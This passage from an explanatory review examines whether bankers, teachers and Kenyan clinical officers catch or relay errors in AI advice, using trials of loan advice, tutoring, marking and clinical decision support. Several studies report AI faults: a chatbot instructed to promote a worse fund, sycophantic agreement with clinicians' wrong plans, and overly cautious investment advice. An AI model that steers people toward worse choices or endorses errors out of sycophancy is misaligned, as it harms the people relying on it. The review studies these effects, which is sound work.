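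Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24 in September 2021. They gave their own rating and recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and then gave a final answer. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation to make the bankers think, and paid them for accuracy. These conditions probably encouraged more independent judgement than an ordinary working day does.

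The bankers made the same recommendation as the AI in 58.5% of cases before seeing its rating and in 70% afterwards, which left 81 disagreements in 270 cases. Their final recommendations were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Because only two recommendations were possible, either the banker or the AI was right in every disagreement, so the 3-point difference means that the bankers were right in about 45% of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice, but it did not improve it either.

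For the second stage, the researchers picked ten of the loans and used the bankers' most common advice on each. The table shows the four loans on which the AI or the bankers were wrong.

| Loan | AI | Bankers with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loan at 18.25% | Decline | Decline | Repaid |
| Credit card debt at 9.99% | Invest | Invest | Defaulted |
| Renovation at 15.99% | Decline | Invest | Repaid |
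| Renovation at 19.99% | Invest | Decline | Repaid |

The bankers corrected one of the AI's three errors, kept two and added one of their own. The pass-through rate was therefore 67%, but it is based on only three errors. On the loan that defaulted, the bankers' most common risk rating was two steps higher than the AI's, yet their most common recommendation was still to invest.

About 11 bankers had assessed each loan, so choosing the most common advice removed one-off mistakes. A customer who sees a single banker does not have that protection.

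### How customers responded

The analysis covers 130 customers who visited two branches in October and November 2021. For each loan, they had €100 to invest or keep, and at least a tenth of them received the real outcome of one decision. They decided first on their own and again after seeing advice. They were randomly split into three groups. In the first, 45 customers learned that the advice came from an AI. In the second, 42 learned that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI. The other 43 saw the same advice as the second group, but with no mention of the AI.

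The table gives the estimated difference in how often customers' final decisions matched the advice. It includes results from a later online version of the experiment with 87 people.

| Comparison | Difference in following advice |
|---|---|
| Banker with AI, against AI alone | +15.5 points |
| The same, riskier loans | +21.3 points |
| The same, safer loans | +9.4 points (could be chance) |
| Banker with AI, against banker with the AI's role hidden | −5.4 points (could be chance) |
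| Online: banker with AI, against AI alone | +7.1 points |
| Online, riskier loans | +8.9 points |
| Online, safer loans | +3.7 points (could be chance) |

The bankers had changed the rating or the recommendation on six of the ten loans, so only the other four allow a direct comparison. On those four, 69% of customers' first decisions, made without advice, matched what the AI would advise. After customers received the advice from the AI alone, 68% of their final decisions matched it, so it had no net effect. Among customers who received the same advice from a banker with AI, agreement rose by about 14 points, from 66% to 79%.

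The descriptions of the advisers may explain some of the difference. Customers in both banker groups read that the manager's commission gave the manager no reason to mislead them, but customers in the AI group read no such assurance. The 2024 online experiment dropped the assurance, gave both groups identical advice on all ten loans, and told both that the advice was right about 70% of the time. The effect in that experiment was about half as large, though the gap between the two estimates could be due to chance.

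### Why a banker made a difference

Yang and colleagues argue that customers followed the banker because of how the advice made them feel, rather than because they thought it was better. Hiding the AI's role did not make customers follow the advice less, which suggests that they were not following it because they valued the combination of human and machine. The larger effect for risky loans also fits this explanation, since people tend to rely on feelings when they are unsure. Online participants expected a banker with AI to be right 76% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker alone 65%, but these expectations did not predict who followed the advice. Emotional trust did, which the researchers measured by asking whether people felt comfortable and content relying on the adviser. A banker's involvement raised this trust mainly among people who were unsure of their own decisions.

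The evidence that emotional trust is the main cause is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the online effect from 7.1 to 5.9 points, leaving most of it unexplained. On average, a banker's involvement raised emotional trust by 0.31 points on the rating scale and belief in the adviser's expertise by 0.34, but either rise could be due to chance. The researchers also measured trust after people had decided, so following the advice may have made some of them feel more comfortable with the adviser.

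The finding about risk might also be explained by customers taking a banker's warning more seriously than a banker's encouragement. Among the four loans with identical advice, the two riskier ones came with a recommendation to decline and the two safer ones with a recommendation to invest.

### Whether wrong advice would travel as far

Customers who knew that a banker had worked with the AI ended up with an estimated 45% more money per loan than those who saw the AI's advice alone. But the estimated effect of the banker comes only from the four loans where both groups received the same advice, because the analysis gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline. The advice was right on all four, so customers could only gain by following it more. The percentage also comes from a logarithmic scale, which gives very heavy weight to losing a whole stake. In euros, if 21 more customers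 in every 100 decline a loan that later defaults, the average saving is about €21 per customer.

The online experiment comes closer to testing how people respond to bad advice, because it used all ten loans. The recommendations were wrong for three of the six riskier loans and right for all four safer ones. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, mainly on the riskier loans. This suggests that they also trusted the bad advice more, but the published results do not separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so the three right recommendations on the riskier loans could account for the whole increase there.

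If customers in the bank had followed wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, at the 68% and 79% rates from the direct comparison, an average customer's ten decisions would have looked like this.

| | AI alone | Banker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 4.8 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 2.0 of 3 | 2.4 of 3 |

The customer still benefits from the banker because most of the advice is right. If seven of the ten recommendations were wrong, the same trust would lead to about 0.8 more bad decisions and only 0.3 more good ones. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about unreliable AI.

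Other research suggests that customers may keep following a banker whose advice keeps failing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received feedback rated an unhelpful AI assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. In another experiment in the paper, people's estimates of how often human advisers erred reflected the advisers' records, but their reliance on the advisers did not. A bank customer would have even less evidence to judge a banker by, since a loan can take years to default.

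### Advice straight from a chatbot

In the pension experiment described earlier, Choi and colleagues randomly gave each employee one of two AI-generated portfolios. One put 60% of the money into products with high or very high risk, and the other put in 20%. On average, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the employees' final portfolios (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). Adding a short written rationale had no detectable effect.

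If the riskier portfolio was wrong for an employee, more than a third of the mistake could therefore have reached that employee's savings plan. People's attachment to their own first choice limited the damage, but it also blocked good advice. Although 27% believed that their original portfolio offered a higher return at lower risk than the AI's, this was true for only 3%. The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether one would have raised the 37%.

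Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, compared chatbots with people in an experiment at the University of Bayreuth. Each participant chose how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. One fund took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 45 units, the first fund leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91, or 39.1 units before market growth, and the second leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97, or 37.8, so the first is better whatever the market does. For someone investing all 100, the second is better, at 91.2 against 89.2.

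The researchers instructed a chatbot, GPT-5 mini, to promote a randomly chosen fund. They also paid each human adviser a commission if the participant chose the fund assigned to that adviser. The table shows the share of participants who chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
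| Lay person | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. Telling participants that the bank might profit from their choice did not weaken the influence of the bank's chatbot. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

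Lay people steered participants clearly less than the chatbots did. When promoting the worse fund, the professionals steered participants almost as much as the chatbots did, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 200 participants had a professional adviser, and Greubel and colleagues treat that part of the experiment as exploratory.

The two experiments varied different things, which may explain why a human made advice more influential at the bank but not in Bayreuth. In the direct comparison at the bank, both groups saw the same rating and recommendation, without any argument, and only the description of the adviser changed. In Bayreuth, each adviser wrote its own arguments, and an AI rater that did not know who had written them scored the chatbots' arguments 6.2 out of 9 for persuasiveness and the humans' 4.7. The human advisers in Bayreuth were also strangers in a text chat, whereas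 the bank's customers were in their own branch. A banker who repeats a chatbot's arguments in her own name might be more persuasive than either alone, but neither experiment tested this.

Other comparisons of human and AI advice also produced conflicting results. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* reports no material difference in how closely people followed investment suggestions from a human and from an AI. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Merkle in which people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's. The bank experiment took place before ChatGPT existed, and people may trust AI advice more now.

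The disagreement matters because, as derived earlier, a professional reduces harm only if the pass-through rate is below direct uptake divided by relayed uptake. In the bank experiment, that ratio is 68 ÷ 79, or 0.86, so a banker who adds no errors must correct more than 14% of the AI's errors to reduce harm. In the Bayreuth experiment, about 65% of participants followed a chatbot's advice to buy the worse fund and 62% followed a professional's. If people respond to relayed AI advice as they did to those professionals' advice, the ratio is slightly above 1, and a professional who corrects nothing does not increase the harm.

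### Errors that an adviser would have to catch

A drug dose can be checked against a reference value, but reasonable advisers can disagree about how much of a client's savings belongs in stocks. Researchers who audit AI financial advice therefore often test which factors change the advice instead of comparing it with one right answer.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, tested how much AI investment advice depends on how much financial risk clients say they are willing to take. In a US survey that asked the same people about their willingness to take risk in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven current models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the risk answer. When the answer differed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on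 the model. Repeating an identical question moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

For a client with $100,000, that is a difference of $24,000 to $35,000 in stocks, possibly because she ticked a neighbouring box on a bad day. Some changed answers will have reflected real changes of mind, especially as the financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But an adviser who sees only one form and one sensible-looking portfolio can't tell that a slightly different answer would have changed the portfolio so much. Human advisers also rely on this question, though Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which an LLM's advice responded to it about three times as strongly as human advisers' advice did.

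An adviser can reduce this effect by asking the client about the changed answer. In a scripted test, a simulated client changed her answer by one level. When the models gave advice at once, the recommended stock share moved by 33.5 percentage points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client explained that she had picked the wrong statement, it moved by only 1.9 points. The models still adjusted their advice fully when she confirmed that the change was deliberate. Real clients will often give vaguer replies. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable worked less well, because they then recommended 22% in stocks, instead of 4%, to clients who had refused to take any risk.

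A second fault is that the advice barely uses the client's profile beyond stated risk tolerance. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, then fitted simple statistical models to find which client details predicted the results. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Newer models in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues did take age into account. Among clients who gave the highest risk answer, they recommended 85% in stocks for those under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 or over.

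Ross and Lo point out that this fault is hard to detect by checking individual recommendations, because each one can look reasonable and its explanation can mention details that had little effect on the portfolio. An adviser could test for it by changing the client's income or retirement date, asking again, and checking whether the portfolio changes when it should.

AI advice can also be too cautious. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with 190 professional advisers on the same ten fictional wealthy clients and found that the models recommended safer portfolios on average. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes an expanded comparison with nine LLMs, in which the most cautious advice could cost a client up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years.

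It is unclear whether advisers would correct this caution well, because the 190 professionals surveyed in 2019 and 2020 never saw the AI's recommendations. Professionals who held more shares themselves also tended to hold more for their real clients, so an adviser who overrides a cautious model may be replacing its bias with her own. Research described by MIT Sloan found other faults: AI advice differed by the client's gender, and more detailed instructions improved advice on saving but not on rebalancing a portfolio.

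### A missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which licensed financial advisers received AI advice with planted errors, as doctors did in the experiment by Qazi's team. The study of the 27 German bankers comes closest, but the AI's errors there occurred naturally, and the bankers saw a risk rating instead of a fluent, fully argued plan.

The Bayreuth funds would make such an experiment possible because one fund is worse for a given client whatever the market does. Researchers could show advisers a client's file, record their choice, and then show them an AI-written recommendation that favours the better fund for some clients and the worse fund for others. They could then give some clients the advisers' final advice and others the AI's original advice, as Yang and colleagues did. This would measure the pass-through rate and both kinds of uptake in one experiment, including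 uptake of advice known to be wrong.

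## Trials and audits of AI-written teaching material

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which Google and the online learning company Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, in mathematics lessons with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The trial tracked the model's drafts, teachers' edits to them and pupils' results, but the researchers did not deliberately add errors to the drafts.

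### Tutors who approved every message

For seven weeks in May and June 2025, the pupils answered multiple-choice questions on Eedi's platform and received help if they got the first question in a unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform then randomly decided whether one of 17 experienced teachers would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM. A supervising tutor had to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until it was good enough to send as the tutor's own. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same either way, and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot.

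Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share is 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Tutors most commonly edited drafts to fix the pacing, because LearnLM often kept questioning pupils who had already found the answer and wanted to move on.

| Help received | Right on second attempt | Right on any later question in the unit | Right on first question of the next unit |
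|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Pupils did about as well with LearnLM supervised by a tutor as with a tutor alone. Those with LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next unit, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. No group received LearnLM's drafts without a tutor's review, so the trial cannot show how much the review contributed.

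### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited drafts and found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one draft, LearnLM wrote a message asking a pupil to explain how he had got 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9. The tutor changed the 2 to a 3, which is correct, and sent the rest unchanged. Because only one character changed, this correction is among the minimal edits in the 76.4%. In another draft, LearnLM wrote that a pupil had chosen "certain", and the tutor corrected this to "impossible".

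Tutors had corrected all five errors that the review found, but they may have missed others. The review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it could not find errors in the 2,691 they had sent unchanged. The pass-through rate is therefore unknown. Even if those 2,691 drafts contained no errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 48% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for five catches out of five).

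The trial also provides little evidence of how often a tired tutor would catch an error. Each tutor reviewed about 213 drafts on average, and at least 12 of the 17 corrected none of the five errors. In a later simulation with six tutors, LearnLM's help raised the number of chats a tutor could handle at once from 2.3 to 3.5. The researchers estimated that this would cut the cost of a session from £1.00 to £0.86. With 3.5 chats at once and about eight turns in a session, a tutor would approve a message roughly every 11 seconds. A company could save more by giving each tutor more chats, but the tutor would then have less time to check each message.

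LearnLM had unusually good information to work from, including the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Other systems have had higher error rates. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a statistics mock exam (7%), even though the instructors had supplied the correct answers. This rate is not directly comparable with LearnLM's because the LearnLM review left out unedited messages.

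A teacher who prepares a week's lessons with AI may have to check pages of material, rather than the single line a tutor checks in a chat, and no pupil will reply to reveal a misunderstanding before the lesson. She has more time because nobody is waiting for an answer, but fixing a faulty worksheet takes more work than changing a digit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

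### Planted errors in marking and tutoring

Experiments with planted errors can measure how often teachers catch them. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors' praise for pupils was effective. Effective praise recognised a pupil's effort, for example, instead of just saying "good job". Participants judged 20 replies without AI and 20 with GPT-4's verdict, which was wrong on four. The table's first column is calculated from the study's other figures.

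| | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors without AI | 75% | 48% | 70% |
| Tutors with AI | 79% | 34% | 70% |
| Others without AI | 78% | 46% | 71% |
| Others with AI | 87% | 25% | 74% |

Tutors who saw the AI's verdict left 66% of its errors uncorrected, and 75% when GPT-4 also gave written reasons. They rejected more of the wrong advice than the other participants did, but also more of the right advice, so the AI barely changed their overall accuracy. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. The tutors' average age was 22, so experienced teachers might have done better.

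Marks are easier to check against a fixed standard. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, either that a colleague had suggested the mark or that an AI had, and then asked for the teacher's own mark. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the deserved mark.

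| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 points too high | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After statistical adjustment, teachers' marks were 0.3 points further from the fair mark when a suggested mark that was too low was attributed to an AI rather than a colleague. The label made no clear difference when the suggested mark was too high. Because only the label changed, this design avoids the objection to the Qazi team's trial. The results suggest that the AI label makes a fairly small difference, since teachers' marks were far from the fair mark even when the suggestion was attributed to a colleague. But no group marked the same exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much the suggested mark itself changed teachers' grades.

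Goulas and colleagues argue that a harsh mark makes an AI seem more competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, and did so after marking. The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were younger or confident with technology, but not among older or less confident ones, although the differences between groups were uncertain. This is a reason for schools to be cautious about relying on their keenest AI users to catch the AI's mistakes. Real marking is harder than this task, in which teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers.

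### How accurate AI marks are

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's marks for handwritten university exams agreed strongly with human marks but differed by 0.68 marks on average, even with detailed marking instructions. That difference is trivial for most students but could change the grade of someone one mark below a pass. The paper recommends that AI assist instructors but not replace them for students near a grade boundary. The results of Goulas and colleagues suggest that the instructor should mark those students' exams before seeing the AI's mark.

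Teachers could save time by rechecking only the work on which marks disagree. This may help with exams but not with essays, according to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026). The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.40 for exams and −0.28 for essays, where disagreement gave essentially no warning of a wrong mark. The AI markers also relied too heavily on the reference material, so a mistake in a teacher's model answer could affect the mark on every script.

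### Accurate lessons with important gaps

Teachers often try to catch errors before the lesson. Many educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) had noticed false statements in AI output, and many used LLMs only for material they could review before pupils saw it. How well this works depends on what they can check the material against. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher generated a 12-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. Another teacher warned that AI can make wrong content look polished, and that a colleague who doesn't know the subject well would pass it on. Polished visuals can also mislead. Some teachers in *Beyond Text* (2025) were uncritical of what Claude produced for their classrooms, including neat charts of unsourced data.

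A quick accuracy check can catch a wrong answer on a worksheet. *AI Gets Math Wrong Sometimes. How Teachers Deal With Its Shortcomings* (Schwartz, 2024) describes a mathematics teacher who caught errors this way. The same check is much less likely to show that a lesson leaves out something important.

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) audited lesson plans written by older models. In August 2024, they had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write 310 plans for the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum, using one-line prompts based on what ten local history teachers said they would type. They classified each of the 2,230 activities in the plans by the kind of thinking it required and by whether it included the history or views of different social groups. They did not measure factual accuracy, so the audit gives no error rate.

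Only 10% of the activities required pupils to analyse, evaluate or create, while 45% required only recall, and 94% had no multicultural content. One ChatGPT plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability did not mention the Americans with Disabilities Act or any campaigner for women's or disabled people's rights. Every sentence in such a plan could be true, so a teacher who checked each fact would not find the omissions unless she also compared the plan with what the lesson ought to cover.

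A lesson on disability rights that omits the main US disability rights law is incomplete by almost any standard. How much multicultural content a civics lesson needs is harder to judge, because it depends partly on educational values, and some of the activities covered narrow topics such as the structure of state government. Trust and colleagues had no comparison group of teacher-written plans, and they cite research that found similar weaknesses in lessons teachers buy online, so their audit does not show that AI made lesson planning worse. Today's models may also write better plans, especially from more detailed prompts.

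Developers can check for weak content before it reaches teachers. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body in England, offers a lesson-planning tool called Aila, which draws on Oak's library of lessons. In *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues used a second AI to rate 4,985 lessons, and it identified the wrong options in multiple-choice quizzes as a weak point. In some questions, for example, the right answer was a positive trait and all the wrong ones were negative, so a pupil could guess the answer without knowing the subject.

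To check the AI's ratings, 20 of Oak's teachers rated 311 of the questions. Agreement between the AI and the teachers was 0.17 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.32 after Oak added the teachers' reasoning to the AI's instructions. Oak also used the findings to improve Aila's quizzes. An automatic checker can cover far more lessons than teachers can, but agreement of 0.32 is too low for the checker to replace their judgement. The test covered only the quality of wrong options, so it does not show how well the checker finds factual errors.

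### Why classroom errors are hard to trace

Pupils have difficulty noticing errors because they are still learning the subject. Even university students who know that a text contains mistakes can miss them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students checked a ChatGPT solution with three errors. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student worked through the problem independently, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and did not know what to do next.

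Pupils also have little reason to question a mistake in their favour. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes earlier research in which students were less likely to suspect an error when an automatic grader wrongly marked their answer correct, and these errors harmed their learning. A pupil who might complain about losing a mark unfairly probably won't complain about gaining one, and may keep the misconception until an exam.

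A faulty worksheet can also reach many pupils at once. A teacher who uses it with four classes of 30 gives it to 120 pupils, whereas a wrong message in the LearnLM trial would have reached one. The larger audience makes it more likely that a pupil or parent will object. If nobody does, the whole year group learns the same mistake, and its shared wrong answers may look like the result of a difficult topic instead of a bad worksheet. By the time the exam results arrive, the teacher may no longer know which materials came from an AI. A lawsuit is also unlikely to uncover the error, because courts rarely enforce a duty to teach well.

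Even a large randomised trial can detect harm without finding its cause. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools an AI assistant, which the teachers used mostly to write lecture notes, exercises and exams. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks in spring 2025. Pupils whose teachers had the assistant were 0.11 standard deviations less motivated. Average achievement did not change, but achievement fell among pupils of the lower-performing teachers.

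Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise AI material while weaker ones use it unchanged, which would give weaker teachers a higher pass-through rate. But the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they cannot tell whether factual errors, duller lessons or something else lowered the pupils' results. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of this assistant rather than of AI in general.

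## Studies of AI decision support in working clinics

A clinic's computer can record what the professional first wrote, what the AI advised, and what the professional then changed, a record that the Turkish schools lacked. The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently and has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

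### A tool that checks after the clinician has decided

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the medical record. Each time a clinician moves on from a completed field, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The reply contains a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

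Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

In many of the experiments described earlier, clinicians saw the AI's answer while they were still deciding, so they could adopt a wrong answer if they didn't notice the mistake. AI Consult instead comments on a decision the clinician has already recorded. If it misses her mistake, the patient gets the same care as without it, unless the green tick discourages her from reconsidering. It adds an error only when an alert leads her to replace her decision with a worse one.

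The separation is incomplete because an alert about the history can arrive before the clinician has chosen a diagnosis. The model also sees the diagnosis it is checking, and the sycophancy experiments suggest that this makes it more likely to agree with her.

A check can also come too late. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and retracting it was uncomfortable.

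### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from late January to mid-April 2025. Korom's team compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March, after a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not.

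Raters found one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits with the tool and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that they still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

The raters saw only the clinicians' written notes. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and a clinician who examines a child properly but writes little may look worse than one who records everything. The raters' agreement on what counted as an error was only fair (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the authors.

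In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group told Penda they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% answered the call. Patients prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. If so, a clinic cannot rely on dissatisfied patients to reveal bad prescriptions.

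### Why better decisions may not change short-term outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, which ran from April to July 2025 with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

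After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 90 patients and those without it saw 585. At another, they saw 1,088 and 401, respectively. If failures were more common at clinics where the AI group saw most of the patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

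The researchers had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000 patients. In the earlier study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. Preventing that many errors would lead to ten fewer failures only if about one in seven of them would otherwise have caused a failure within two weeks. If the share were one in 50, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000, far too few for this trial to detect.

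Most errors in primary care probably do less short-term damage than that. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that clear up without treatment. Other errors take longer than 14 days to do harm. If the clinical officer had sent the boy with the heart defect home and his cold had cleared up, a two-week follow-up might have recorded the visit as a success.

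A standard calculation using the trial's other assumptions suggests that detecting a true fall of 23% would take about 43,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

It is also possible that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as more appropriate. But the trial detected no difference in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed an improvement.

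### How clinicians handled the tool's advice

The closest field measurement of the pass-through rate comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an audit of an earlier version of AI Consult. In that version, clinicians clicked a button to ask for advice on the notes they had written so far. For the audit, physicians compared the first note, the AI's reply and the final note for 1,469 consultations. The table shows the results alongside those of the two later studies.

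| | Audit, July–September 2024 | Quality-improvement study, early 2025 | Randomised trial, April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or inappropriate advice | 7.8% of replies | No independent review of advice | 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts |
| How often advice had little or no effect | No AI-prompted change in 62% of consultations | Alert still red at the end of 20% of visits, after coaching | 23% of red alerts ignored, 57% followed in part |
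| Harm traced to the advice | None | None | None |

Reviewers in the audit considered 115 of the replies harmful. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so at least part of it reached the final notes in 67 cases (58%). By contrast, the audit team estimates that clinicians acted on 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient.

Clinicians therefore seem to have followed bad advice more readily than good, but the comparison is partly unfair. When the team re-examined the most serious cases, it found that most were omissions, in which the AI failed to correct an error rather than introducing one. For example, it endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's first note. Clinicians could "adopt" such advice by leaving their plans alone, whereas following good advice meant changing them. The ratings were also subjective,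 and a single reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 most serious cases.

Some mistakes were easy for a local clinician to spot. The model read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although blood oxygen tends to be lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Clinicians ignored good advice more often than they adopted bad advice. In 362 of the audited consultations, they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the AI. The automatic version had the same problem at first. Penda ran it invisibly in the comparison group, which showed how many red alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference.

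Penda's managers then coached clinicians and showed them how their rates of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% lower in the period with coaching.

This kind of coaching is risky because the score rewards clinicians for clearing an alert whether or not the alert is right. The coaching may raise relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance. Raters found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, so many clinicians may have been right to leave those diagnoses alone. Raters also found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the final verdict on treatment was green.

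In the trial, the expert panel judged clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified in 72% of cases. Since the panel rated 92% of the alerts as fully or mostly safe and appropriate, clinicians probably erred most often by ignoring good advice or following only part of it.

The studies traced no harm to the tool, which is encouraging, but they could easily have missed rare harm. Even if the trial's reviewers would have recognised every case, finding none among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients a year.

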